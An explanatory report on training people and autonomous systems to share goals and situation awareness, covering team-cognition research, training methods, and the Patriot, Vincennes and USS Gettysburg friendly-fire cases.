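# Training people and autonomous systems to share goals and situational awareness

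## What shared goals and shared situational awareness are

A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and at least one autonomous system that depend on each other to reach a common goal. The system may be a robot, a drone, the control computer of a missile battery or software. Because the system makes some decisions on its own, the person has to keep track of what it is doing and what it will do next, and the system often needs some record of what the person is doing too. When the person's understanding and the system's record are compatible, researchers say the team has shared situation awareness. Most of the research comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment.

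Suppose a firefighter and a tracked robot are searching a damaged building, she on the ground floor and the robot on the floor above. She hears tapping behind a wall near the east stair. She assumes the robot's microphones have picked it up too, so she waits at the foot of the stair for the robot to come down with its thermal camera. But the robot has no microphone. It is programmed to cover as many rooms as possible before its battery runs out, and its laser scanner has just measured a shift in the east stair, so it marks the stair as unsafe and drives west to the next unsearched room. The warning goes to a tablet in the firefighter's pack. Although each choice was sensible given the information behind it, she is now waiting under a failing staircase for a robot that is moving away from her, and nobody reaches the person behind the wall.

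### Situation awareness and how researchers measure it

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1988 as having three levels. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report concerned mainly with military operations, uses her definition. Perception, the first level, is noticing what matters, such as the tapping, the shifted stair and the robot's position. Comprehension is understanding what these things mean for the task, for example that the shifted stair closes a route. Projection is predicting what will happen next. The firefighter may hear the robot's tracks overhead and still fail to project that it is about to leave.

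Failures of perception can be surprisingly basic. In December 1972, an Eastern Airlines crew preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and flew into the Florida Everglades. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, who worked at a US Navy training centre, describe the crash in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*. They also cite an analysis of 175 military aircraft mishaps attributed to human error, most of which the analysts traced to problems of situation awareness.

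That kind of evidence can be circular. If investigators infer from a crew's mistake that the crew lost situation awareness, they cannot then use the loss to explain the mistake. The freeze-probe method avoids this problem by questioning people before the outcome is known. Participants carry out a task in a simulator. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment they cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks them questions such as where the robot is, whether the east stair is usable and which room the robot will enter next. The simulator records the true state, so each answer can be marked right or wrong, and the questions can cover each of Endsley's three levels separately.

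To measure shared situation awareness, the experimenter pauses a simulation, asks both members about what both need to know, and compares their answers. Agreement alone is a poor measure, since two people can agree on something false. If one member is a machine, the experimenter has to get its answers another way, perhaps by reading the map and task list in its memory. Most real operations cannot be paused this way. Asking questions while the task runs avoids the interruption. Self-ratings are even easier to collect, but people cannot report information they do not realize they missed.

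The National Academies committee cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies, in several fields, in which situation awareness predicted performance. Critics of her meta-analysis object that it included only positive and statistically significant correlations, which guaranteed a favourable result and inflated the average effect. The objection seems right, and it weakens the claim about how strong the link is in general. Freeze probes can still be used to find out what a particular crew did and did not know.

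### Mental models, and what a team has to share

A mental model is a person's or machine's lasting knowledge of how a task, a system or a teammate works. People use it to explain what they see and to predict what comes next. It builds up over weeks of training and experience, whereas situation awareness is about the present moment and goes out of date in seconds. The two are easy to confuse because a bad mental model produces bad situation awareness. The firefighter's belief that the robot can hear is a fault in her mental model. It led her to misjudge what the robot knew, even though she had noticed everything in the building.

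Training mostly develops mental models, since no instructor can teach in advance where a particular stair will shift. But the National Academies committee points out that when a machine can take over or hand back jobs during the work, the division of labour is no longer stable enough to learn once, and everybody has to keep track of it too.

Team members can share situational awareness without knowing all the same things. Endsley says a team has good *team* situation awareness if every member knows what his or her own job requires, and good *shared* situation awareness if the members have the same picture of the things that more than one of them needs. Stout and colleagues give the example of a two-seat fighter. The pilot probably doesn't need to understand in detail how the radar works, because that is the other officer's job, but does need to know when the radar scope fails to show some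 crucial piece of flight information, so as to supply it. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, describe shared awareness as a matter of "compatible and mutually informed understandings". Copying everything to everyone would bury the useful items. Compatibility is also the only realistic standard for a person and a machine, because they start from different sensors and interpret the readings with different models.

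The team in the damaged building failed to share four things, one of which was the goal. The firefighter wanted to reach the person behind the wall, while the robot's software was maximising the number of rooms searched. For the first ten minutes nobody could have told these goals apart, because searching rooms served both. The National Academies committee says that teammates need to understand the overall goal, but that their individual goals may differ as long as they do not conflict. The committee also admits that the meaning of "goal alignment", a common phrase in this literature, is unclear.

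The firefighter and the robot also had different information about the current state, since the robot's map lacked the tapping and she did not know about the stair. They did not share a division of tasks either, because she had given the robot a job (bring the camera) that was not on its task list. She was also wrong about what it could do. The remedy depends on which of these has failed. With a tablet on her wrist, she would have known about the stair, but the robot's objective would still have counted rooms. She would have learned from a short demonstration before the search that the robot had no microphone.

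A person and a machine working together need to know what each of them can do. The person needs to know how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. The machine may need to estimate whether the person is busy or tired, and to gauge its own limits so that it can ask for help in time. The committee calls this knowledge of its own limits AI self-awareness, a term it uses only for tracking performance and not to suggest consciousness.

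### Two theories of team cognition

Team cognition is a general term for whatever lets a team assess a situation and make decisions as a unit. Researchers disagree about where to look for it.

Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and their co-authors attributed good team coordination to shared knowledge. They argued that members of a good team hold shared mental models, meaning models similar enough for each member to anticipate the others. According to Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, these models cover the equipment, the task, the members' strengths and weaknesses, and how members have to interact. A pilot who can predict what the radar officer will need can supply it without being asked, so the crew can coordinate even when there is no time to talk.

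Stout and colleagues divide the knowledge further. Declarative knowledge covers facts and relationships, such as who has which role. Procedural knowledge covers steps and their order. Strategic knowledge covers which cues should trigger which response, what to do if a plan fails, and how to proceed when information is missing. They suspect that strategic knowledge matters most, because teams draw on it when conditions change. They also concede that experiments are needed to determine which portions must be shared.

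Their earliest evidence comes from B-29 bomber crews. In a study published in 1952, Hemphill and Rush gave each crew member a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven others in the aircraft. Crews whose members scored higher also received higher effectiveness ratings. This correlation fits the theory, but able or experienced crews might both know more about each other's work and fly better for other reasons. Stout and colleagues call such support indirect and say that very few studies had measured shared mental models and related them to performance. The evidence has improved since. The National Academies committee cites later research, including work from 2000 and 2010, in which both the similarity and the accuracy of members' models contributed to how well teams worked.

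*Interactive team cognition* (2013), by the Arizona State University psychologist Nancy Cooke and her colleagues, makes three claims: team cognition is an activity, not a property or product of the team; researchers should measure it at the level of the whole team; and it cannot be separated from its context. In *Team Cognition as Interaction*, Cooke contrasts this view with the tradition that ties a team's thinking to what individuals know and how that knowledge is distributed. An observer applying her view in the damaged building would spend little time testing the firefighter's knowledge of robot design. The observer would instead record who sent what to whom, and when, and would find that a warning had reached a tablet nobody was looking at.

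Working dogs are a good example in support of Cooke's theory. A search dog and its handler presumably have very different ideas of what they are doing, and a questionnaire can't measure the dog's, but they coordinate well and an observer can measure how. Observers can also measure how people coordinate with machines whose internal models are nothing like a person's. But a team can communicate smoothly while misunderstanding the situation, and members have to know something about each other's jobs to judge what information is worth passing on. The theories are less opposed than they sound. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on crews who work with ships from a distance, examines both how knowledge comes to be shared and what the shared knowledge is.

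The choice does affect training, though. If team cognition is shared knowledge, trainers can do much of their work in a classroom. They can teach each member the others' roles, test everyone individually, and expect a newcomer who passes the same test to fit in quickly. If it is interaction, the members have to practise together under conditions like those of the job, individual test scores are a poor measure of the team, and even a well-qualified newcomer will disrupt it until new habits form.

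### Three ways to train a team

The National Academies committee picks out three methods that dominate the literature on human teams.

Procedural training is repeated practice of a standard way of doing a task, with reinforcement for doing it correctly. Organisations use it where workload and stress are high and departing from the standard can be dangerous. For example, the firefighter and the robot's operators might drill a fixed exchange in which she confirms every warning about a route before anyone moves. The drill would make both sides predictable, at least in the situations its designers had thought of.

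Cross-training means teaching each team member the duties of the others. In its strongest form, members swap roles. A firefighter who had spent an hour driving the robot from its sensor feeds would have learned that it could not hear. Cross-training is the natural method for anyone who thinks teammates should share knowledge, and the committee says it improves shared understanding and how members interact.

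In perturbation training, the instructor disrupts the task, for instance by cutting the radio link halfway through a search, so that the team has to find another way to coordinate. The aim is to make members more flexible by teaching them to notice when their usual pattern has stopped working and to build a new one. This fits Cooke's view of where team cognition lies. Researchers have tested both role-swapping and planned disruption with robots as well as with human teams.

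Procedural training reduces variety, while perturbation training adds it. According to the committee, research has not yet established when a human-AI team needs each kind.

### Whether a machine can be a teammate

All three methods assume that a person and a machine can form a team, which some researchers deny. Drawing on what was known about human teams, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, that they may therefore prove untrustworthy, and that people will reject them. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book on human-centred AI, Shneiderman quotes their conclusion that robots "fail as teammates" and their reason, which is that the word "teammate" leads people to expect a human partner and then be disappointed.

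Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, adds that calling computers partners blurs who is responsible, because computers are never legally or morally accountable. He also thinks the metaphor leads to bad engineering. For example, one design team had a rescue robot describe its camera images to the operator in text messages, as a human scout might, although sending the images themselves would have been faster and given more detail. He prefers "tele-bots", devices that a person controls from a distance but that may be highly automated, such as the Da Vinci surgical robot. Much of what he recommends resembles supervisory control, in which the machine runs the process while a person sets the goals, monitors and intervenes.

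*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the disagreement over whether a computer should be a partner or a tool to J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 hoped to think with a computer as one thinks with a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 wanted machines to extend a person's own abilities. This history may be a little too neat, since even Licklider left it to humans to set the goals and criteria.

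The National Academies committee answers the critics by defining a team by its function, as a set of members with different roles who depend on each other to reach a common goal. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but they are tools because neither takes on a role or adjusts to what the soldier does. A machine that does both can count as a team member. The committee notes that armed forces have long worked with animals, and it denies that "teammate" implies equal ability, equal authority or any loss of human control. McCarthy (2023) put the question to other human-factors researchers in *Tools or Teammates?*, and Cooke replied that it may be better to regard machine teammates "as members of another species".

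Lyons and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of reliance. A pilot trusts an autopilot because it performs a narrow function that the pilot can check. The same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot would have to wonder, as people do about colleagues, whether the drone would help at a critical moment and whether it had detected the same threats.

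Practitioners are often impatient with this debate. Bruni et al., who build such systems, call it "quite sterile" and propose the word "sidekick". In McCarthy's discussion, Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University said that the label matters less than whether people have an accurate mental model of what the machine can do for them and to them. He has a point, and Shneiderman could accept it, since both camps want a human in charge who understands the machine. The functional definition refutes the claim that only humans can belong to a team, but not Groom and Nass's prediction about expectations. The committee's own report cites evidence for that prediction, from 2021 research in which people often wanted autonomous teammates to be as good as human ones or better, which the machines were not. To address this, the committee proposes covering the system's actual limits in training.

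### Whether the methods carry over to machines

When the National Academies committee looked for training material for human-AI teams in 2022, it found a great deal for human teams but none explicitly devoted to teams that include AI. It concluded that nobody yet knew whether methods that work for human teams are adequate and appropriate for human-AI teams. Each of the three methods would need to be adapted and then tested, first for feasibility and then for its effect on performance, communication and shared situation awareness. The committee thought some might fit badly. Cross-training, for example, requires each member to learn the other's job by swapping roles, and a robot with fixed software cannot learn that way.

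Trainers distinguish taskwork, the knowledge and skill that the job demands, from teamwork, which includes knowing who depends on whom and when to offer help. The committee wrote that autonomous team members of the time "simply do not understand teamwork-related concepts". It concluded that designers would first have to build basic ideas of teamwork into the systems, and that training should concentrate on taskwork until then. This was expert opinion based on a reading of the literature, and the report includes no test for whether a machine has begun to understand teamwork.

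Several of its practical recommendations do not depend on that judgement. People should practise with the AI both when it is right and when it is wrong, so that the team can keep working after a failure. Perturbation training may suit this. Simulators should let people and machines train together, which also exposes trainees to events too rare to meet on the job. Because an autonomous teammate can change as it learns, instructors must keep checking that the course still describes it accurately.

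The last problem has grown with software agents that plan and carry out long sequences of actions. Lou and colleagues observe that a model update, a new instruction from the developer or a longer memory can change how such an agent behaves from one session to the next, sometimes without the user's knowledge. The team's shared awareness may then become wrong even though nobody has forgotten anything. Their paper is a theoretical commentary and does not measure how often this happens. They also describe agents that infer a collaborator's intentions and anticipate responses, abilities close to those the committee had found missing four years earlier.

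## Patriot missile crews and the friendly-fire losses of 2003

Decades before today's software agents, soldiers worked with a weapon that could fire without their approval. The US Army fielded Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, in January 1984. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot units made eleven engagements. Nine succeeded against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. These two friendly-fire shootdowns were 18% of engagements, a rate the Army found unacceptable, though the figure does not show how often Patriot misidentified the friendly aircraft that passed its radars safely.

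Most public knowledge of what went wrong comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes from the boards of inquiry's reports, which outsiders cannot check because they are classified. He also has a stake in the account, because he warned the Army in 1992 about relying on Patriot's automation. But the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also reviewed Patriot and called for better training.

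### Two modes of firing

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where a small crew follows the air battle on screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The software classifies each object on the radar, called a track, by type, such as aircraft or ballistic missile.

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot system fires only after an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode is a form of supervisory control that gives the crew few ways to influence an engagement other than halting it.

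Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and tracks are easier to confuse. Hawley calls its software "brittle" because it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each engagement by hand. Patriot seemed to do well against them, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

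### The British Tornado

Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The rules of engagement allowed a battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), an article about a later shootdown, summarises the inquiries into the Tornado's loss. The aircraft's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly. The Patriot crew was undertrained and lacked a piece of equipment that might have prevented the loss. Better training could have addressed only some of these problems.

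Training could have addressed one important part of the problem. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley reports that this information never reached the crews' training or procedures. Crews that knew of the weakness would have had a reason to doubt the label on the screen, though it is less clear what they could have checked in ten seconds.

### The US Navy F-18

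After the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, which kept the system from firing.

Then Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who was running the air battle from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, with the decision to fire to come later. But only standby had been keeping the system from firing, and the first available launcher fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The interceptor was designed to hit its target directly, using its own seeker for the final approach, and the seeker found the F-18.

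This is Hawley's 2017 account. His earlier reports describe the error as a misclassification of the F-18 itself. The difference matters for training because, if the track was false, the crew may never have been looking at the aircraft. Practice in questioning doubtful tracks might then have helped where learning to tell aircraft from missiles would not.

The tactical director's goal was to have the batteries able to fire but holding until someone had decided, while the software was set to engage a ballistic missile as soon as it had a launcher. Nobody could see the difference while the launchers were on standby, because under either goal they did not fire. The director then took "ready" to mean prepared to fire, but the software treated it as permission to fire. A human gunner might have asked him which he meant. Patriot had no way to ask, and it held no record that the commanders wanted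 a second look, because they had expressed that wish only through the status of the launchers.

The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Either way, he failed at projection, since he did not foresee what his order would cause. Teaching operators about the modes would help those who do not know them, but preventing lapses of memory requires a control that makes the mistake harder to commit, which the Army later added. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement and gave the system a way to represent what the commanders had wanted.

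The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew it had engaged an F-18, and he argues that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

### What the crews had learned

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then chief of the Army's air-defence branch, asked how a crew could become vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people at Fort Bliss in Texas, and watching crews train. They found an organisation that prized quick reactions and "trusting the system without question".

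The training was also short. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) estimated that a new officer could qualify to control engagements after about eight months, and an enlisted assistant after about nine. More than half of the enlisted soldiers' initial course dealt with maintenance. Israeli Patriot officers needed at least 31 months to qualify fully, and American air traffic controllers who handle planes between airports needed 28 to 40 months.

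These comparisons are rough. The Israeli figure includes leadership courses and ordinary service in a unit, and Hawley and colleagues give no evidence that Israeli crews make fewer identification errors. They concede that neither organisation necessarily has the right answer. They also cite the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. Other researchers they cite put it at 10,000 hours, and eight months falls well short of either estimate.

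The content of the crews' training mattered as much as its length. The board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for relying on "rote drills" instead of developing judgement. Drills work well for teaching soldiers to move and set up a battery, because the steps come in a fixed order, but in an air battle the next step depends on what the tracks mean. Crews that performed the drills well believed they were ready for combat, as did their commanders.

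The certificates encouraged this belief. Soldiers interviewed for *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) compared the entry-level crew certificate to a "learners permit". One battalion required it within 180 days of a soldier's arrival, and the most advanced certificate within 270. The board considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". This procedural training had produced consistent behaviour, as it should, but had not prepared crews for a situation in which the standard response was wrong.

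### Watching a machine that is usually right

Supervisory control is difficult even for a well-trained crew. Hawley and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which designers automate a job because they think a computer will do it better than a person, then leave a person to notice when the computer is wrong.

People are bad at this kind of monitoring. Their attention fades when nothing unusual happens for hours. They have less to do from moment to moment, but more indicators to watch. They stop checking automation that has worked for a long time, so the more reliable it is, the worse the consequences tend to be when it fails. When something happens, they have to work out the whole situation in very little time, and they may have lost skills they no longer use. The software can also filter out cues that experts use to spot mistakes, which keeps beginners from learning those cues. Hawley concludes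 that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

Good research supports most of these points, but they do not explain the two shootdowns equally well. Nobody measured the crews' attention in 2003. Vane inferred a lack of vigilance after the event, which is the circular reasoning that freeze probes are meant to avoid. The tactical director in the F-18 case does not seem to have been inattentive, since he responded to the track and gave an order. He was mistaken about which mode the system was in, and a more alert person with the same belief would have given the same order.

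### The training that Hawley's group proposed

Hawley's group wanted to train crews in two stages. In the first, soldiers would learn the equipment and practise ordinary air battles until they could handle them dependably. In the second, they would face confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been briefed on, as the Defense Science Board had recommended. The second stage resembles perturbation training, although its surprises come mainly from ambiguous tracks and unreliable software.

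Hawley and Mares explain how to build such a course. The trainer works out which decisions the job requires, then writes events that force the trainees to make them. For example, a crew might practise doubting a classification when given a supposed missile whose speed and height fit an aircraft better. An expert instructor watches and explains afterwards why each decision was right or wrong. A scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start to follow the script they remember. Simply adding the events of 2003 would fail similarly, because crews would learn two more routines and might still miss a third kind of error.

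The group also wanted operators to understand the system's logic in depth, including how reliable it is, what causes its errors and which situations bring them out, so that they know when to trust it and when to check it. This trust calibration depends on developers testing the software until it fails and reporting the results honestly. Hawley and colleagues wrote that even well-prepared operators might be unable to make these judgements, and asked for more research. They also suggested that beginners might do better to learn on less automated equipment, since a system that does everything leaves them little to practise.

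Both stages would take time, so operators would have to stay in their posts longer. The group pointed to the Army's warrant-officer pilots, who remain expert aviators throughout their careers while other officers move on to staff jobs and command. It also wanted crews to train together, and noted that the Navy had reached similar conclusions about judgement and teamwork after one of its cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

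There is little direct evidence for the programme. Hawley's team and the Army's air-defence school tried a version on soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, with new equipment, lessons and expert instructors. The Armed Forces Journal article calls the training effective and well received, but gives no scores and mentions no comparison group. The case for the programme rests mostly on research into how people become experts in other fields.

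### What the Army changed and what it left alone

The Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, made the quickest change. After the F-18 was lost, it barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval, so in Hawley's view this effectively removed Patriot from combat. The units launched nothing more during the invasion, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

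The Army accepted that the system could be wrong and added oversight of firing decisions. It also put incidents like those of 2003 into the training course and taught trainees how to query the system about a classification.

Deeper changes to training proved harder. Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for a 2006 test of new Patriot software intended to fix many of the problems seen in Iraq. The unit completed its training events, but its crews did not reach the performance goals. Friendly-fire errors like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were still common during the test. Hawley points out that testers cannot separate a system's faults from those of a poorly prepared crew, so it is hard to judge the new software from these results.

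Part of the obstacle was administrative. When a test exposed an equipment fault, the Army's evaluators could require the programme manager to plan a fix, but they judged that they had no authority to require the same of the commands responsible for training. After the demonstration with the air-defence school, units could acquire the extra training equipment, according to Armed Forces Journal, but there was little follow-up on the new way of teaching, which the team considered the most important part. The Pentagon's director of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, concluded from a later test that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

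By 2017 the courses were not much longer, and most of the new material had been added to the old curriculum. Operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley writes that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Whether anyone can learn to supervise reliably

After more than 35 years with Patriot, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for a person supervising such a system. He called reliable supervision, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". Yet he did not want to abandon highly automated air defence, and he set out three conditions for using it prudently. Users must accept that the system is fallible and build trust through experience. They need expertise gained from hard cases. And developers must be able to revise a design when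 tests with its users reveal problems, instead of fixing the requirements at the start.

The second requirement seems to call for something he doubts is possible. One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish knowledge from attention. Training can teach an officer where the software is weak, and the officer can use that knowledge hours before an engagement, when choosing a mode or deciding who must confirm a shot. Training probably cannot keep a person alert through weeks of watching, or add much to what an expert can do in ten seconds. If so, prudent use depends heavily on decisions made before an engagement begins.

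In the F-18 case, a commander following Hawley's advice might well have chosen automatic mode too. Hawley thinks ballistic missiles call for more automation than the semi-automatic mode provides, and the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles when the false track appeared. Weapon Safe would have given someone a chance to stop the shot, but against a real missile it would have used up some of the few seconds available.

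Hawley also points to organisations that stay wary for years and rarely have serious accidents, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. These examples are encouraging but only partly relevant. Air traffic controllers direct planes throughout a shift, so their record is weak evidence that people can stay wary when they mostly watch a machine and wait.

The evidence does not establish the strongest version of his doubt, that no amount of training would be enough. The US Army never gave Patriot crews the years of preparation that his group recommended. The crews who continued to make errors after 2003 had modestly revised courses and short assignments, so their errors are evidence only against that kind of training. A fair test would put crews with two or three years of preparation through unfamiliar scenarios in automatic mode and count both the wrong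 shots they stopped and the real missiles they let through.

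## Aegis crews from the Vincennes to the Gettysburg

Aegis is the US Navy's counterpart to Patriot, the combat system on its cruisers and many of its destroyers. It tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, helps the crew work out which are hostile, and guides interceptors towards them. The crew runs it from the combat information center, a room of screens where people with different jobs build a picture of the sky for the captain.

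*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the tasks a crew can automate. By default, a sailor labels each track as friend, unknown or hostile, using its position, speed, radio emissions and reply to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a coded radio query that transponders on friendly aircraft answer. The crew can switch on standing instructions, which the Navy calls doctrines. Some send IFF queries, assign labels or clear false tracks from the screen. Another picks out threatening targets but leaves the firing to the crew. The most automated, Auto-Special, fires at anything that meets preset conditions unless a person stops it. The last two correspond closely to Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes.

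### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. Crew members reported that the approaching airliner was descending towards them, though Aegis data showed it climbing. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, but this did not change the captain's decision.

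Kahn and colleagues conclude that Aegis worked correctly, and they treat the case as one of bias against automation. That label seems doubtful, because a biased crew would have seen the correct altitude and rejected it. This crew seems to have misread the altitude or reported what it expected to see. The display made such mistakes easier because the large screens did not show altitude. An operator had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

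*Machine Failing*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, traces three military accidents, including the Vincennes shootdown, to the way contractors develop software. Operators usually first try a system near the end of development, when changing the design is expensive. The software may then meet every written requirement and still make a vital fact hard to find. On this view, Aegis "worked" only in the narrow sense that the computer had the correct altitude. The captain based his decision on what people in the room told him.

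### Training teams to decide under stress

In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) to study how teams like the one on the Vincennes make decisions and how to train them. Cannon-Bowers and Salas, who had proposed that good teams hold shared mental models, led much of the work on training.

The training included practice under stress. Trainees first learned how stress affects attention and judgement, then practised their skills in calm conditions. After that, instructors gradually added pressure with overlapping radio calls, ambiguous aircraft and shorter deadlines. Each event in a scenario called for a particular response, such as questioning a doubtful label, so that an observer could record whether the team responded that way.

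The debrief afterwards used a method called guided team self-correction. In a conventional debrief, an instructor goes through the exercise from start to finish and tells the team what it did wrong. Here the instructor asked the team to find its own examples, good and bad, under four headings:

- information exchange, which includes passing on what others need before they ask
- communication, meaning whether reports were clear, brief and complete
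- supporting behaviour, such as noticing and correcting a colleague's mistake
- leadership and initiative, including stating priorities

The team then agreed on what to do differently in the next exercise. This brings out assumptions that an instructor cannot see. For example, an operator might explain that he had not mentioned an aircraft's altitude because he thought the captain could see the same number.

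Leaders also learned to periodically say aloud what they thought was happening. Without these updates, an operator may have the right number and not realize that anyone needs it. If the captain of the Vincennes had announced, "I think this is a fighter and it is diving at us," anyone who could see that the aircraft's altitude was rising would have known he was wrong.

Researchers tested parts of this approach in controlled experiments. In *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning*, Volpe, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Spector (1996) tested whether knowing a teammate's job helps. They randomly assigned 80 male students, working in pairs, to receive or not receive training in their partner's role, and to have a light or heavy workload. The cross-trained pairs showed better teamwork, communication and task performance. The researchers also predicted that workload would change the size of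 the benefit, but the results did not support this. With only about ten pairs in each of the four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

Smith-Jentsch and colleagues (2008) tested the debriefing method in *Guided Team Self-Correction*. In one study, teams that used it formed more accurate mental models of teamwork than teams given a conventional debrief. In a second study, teams that used it also worked together better and got better results. The two debriefs differed in both how much the team took part and how the discussion was organised, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Entin and Serfaty taught teams to anticipate what teammates would need, so that they could coordinate with less explicit discussion when stress rose. Those teams improved on their own earlier scores and did better than a control group.

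The results are encouraging, but they come from exercises, so they do not show how long the habits last at sea or whether a team with them would have avoided shooting down the airliner.

### Army and Navy practice compared

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation can create or reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The two systems have similar capabilities, but the Army and the Navy used them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and Army training relied on drills. In the Navy, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Navy training material also warned crews that the equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards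 the human.

This account of who decides to fire is plausible, but it is weaker evidence of how much crews trust what is on their screens, because manuals describe what crews are supposed to do and the paper does not measure what they actually do. Ballistic missiles also gave the Army a practical reason to prefer automatic fire, whatever its culture.

A 1991 Navy manual quoted in the paper complicates the contrast. According to the manual, IFF may well be malfunctioning, and crews should send aircraft to look at the contact. If there is no time for that and no correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor could therefore fully accept that IFF was unreliable and still shoot down a friendly aircraft whose reply had failed to appear.

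The paper came out in November 2024. The following month, an Aegis cruiser fired on two of the Navy's own jets.

### The night of 21 December 2024

The USS Gettysburg was responsible for air defence in the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which was fighting Houthi forces in Yemen. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, the Gettysburg was the first ship of its class to go through a deep modernisation that included major air-defence upgrades.

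The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. The times below come from the account in Air Force Times and are in Universal Time. It was already early morning on 22 December local time.

That evening the carrier launched its first strikes on Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft automatically exchange their positions, had gone down for about three hours.

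The defending jets then received orders to return to the carrier. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the watch in the Gettysburg's combat information center was changing over at that point. A helicopter was also landing, which meant reducing the coverage of the ship's main radar. The ship's IFF and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead were both malfunctioning. The returning jets showed up as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

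At 11:25 p.m. the Gettysburg fired at an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other aircraft. The jet's two crew members saw the launch and at first thought the ship was shooting at a drone. They ejected when the missile turned towards them, and both survived.

Ninety-two seconds after the first shot, the Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). That pilot was about to eject when he saw the missile's motor burn out. He waited, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The cruiser was preparing to fire at a third jet when someone on board yelled "abort".

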